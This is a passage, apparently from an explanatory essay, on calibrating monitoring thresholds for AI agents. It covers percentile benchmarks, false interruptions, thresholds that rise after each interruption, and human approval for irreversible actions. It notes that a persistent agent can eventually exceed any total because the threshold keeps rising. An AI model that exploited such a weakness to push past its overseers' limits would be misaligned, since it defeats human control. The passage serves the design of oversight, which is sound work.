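Like a diagnostic reference level, a benchmark from past runs only shows what is usual. If the earlier agents were careless, the threshold will be too high. A threshold at the 95th percentile will also interrupt some harmless work by design, since about one normal run in 20 exceeds it. An operator with 2,000 normal runs a day should expect about 100 interruptions a day for each quantity she tracks. That is tolerable if the agent only has to reconsider, but it could exhaust a human reviewer.

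A persistent agent can also eventually exceed any total, because the threshold rises by half with each interruption. After five, it is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 times its original level. For irreversible actions, the operator could instead require a person's approval at each threshold, with an exception for urgent protective steps. She would then need someone on duty whenever the agent is working. If the agent reaches the threshold at three in the morning and nobody answers until nine, the threshold acts as a cap for those six hours.
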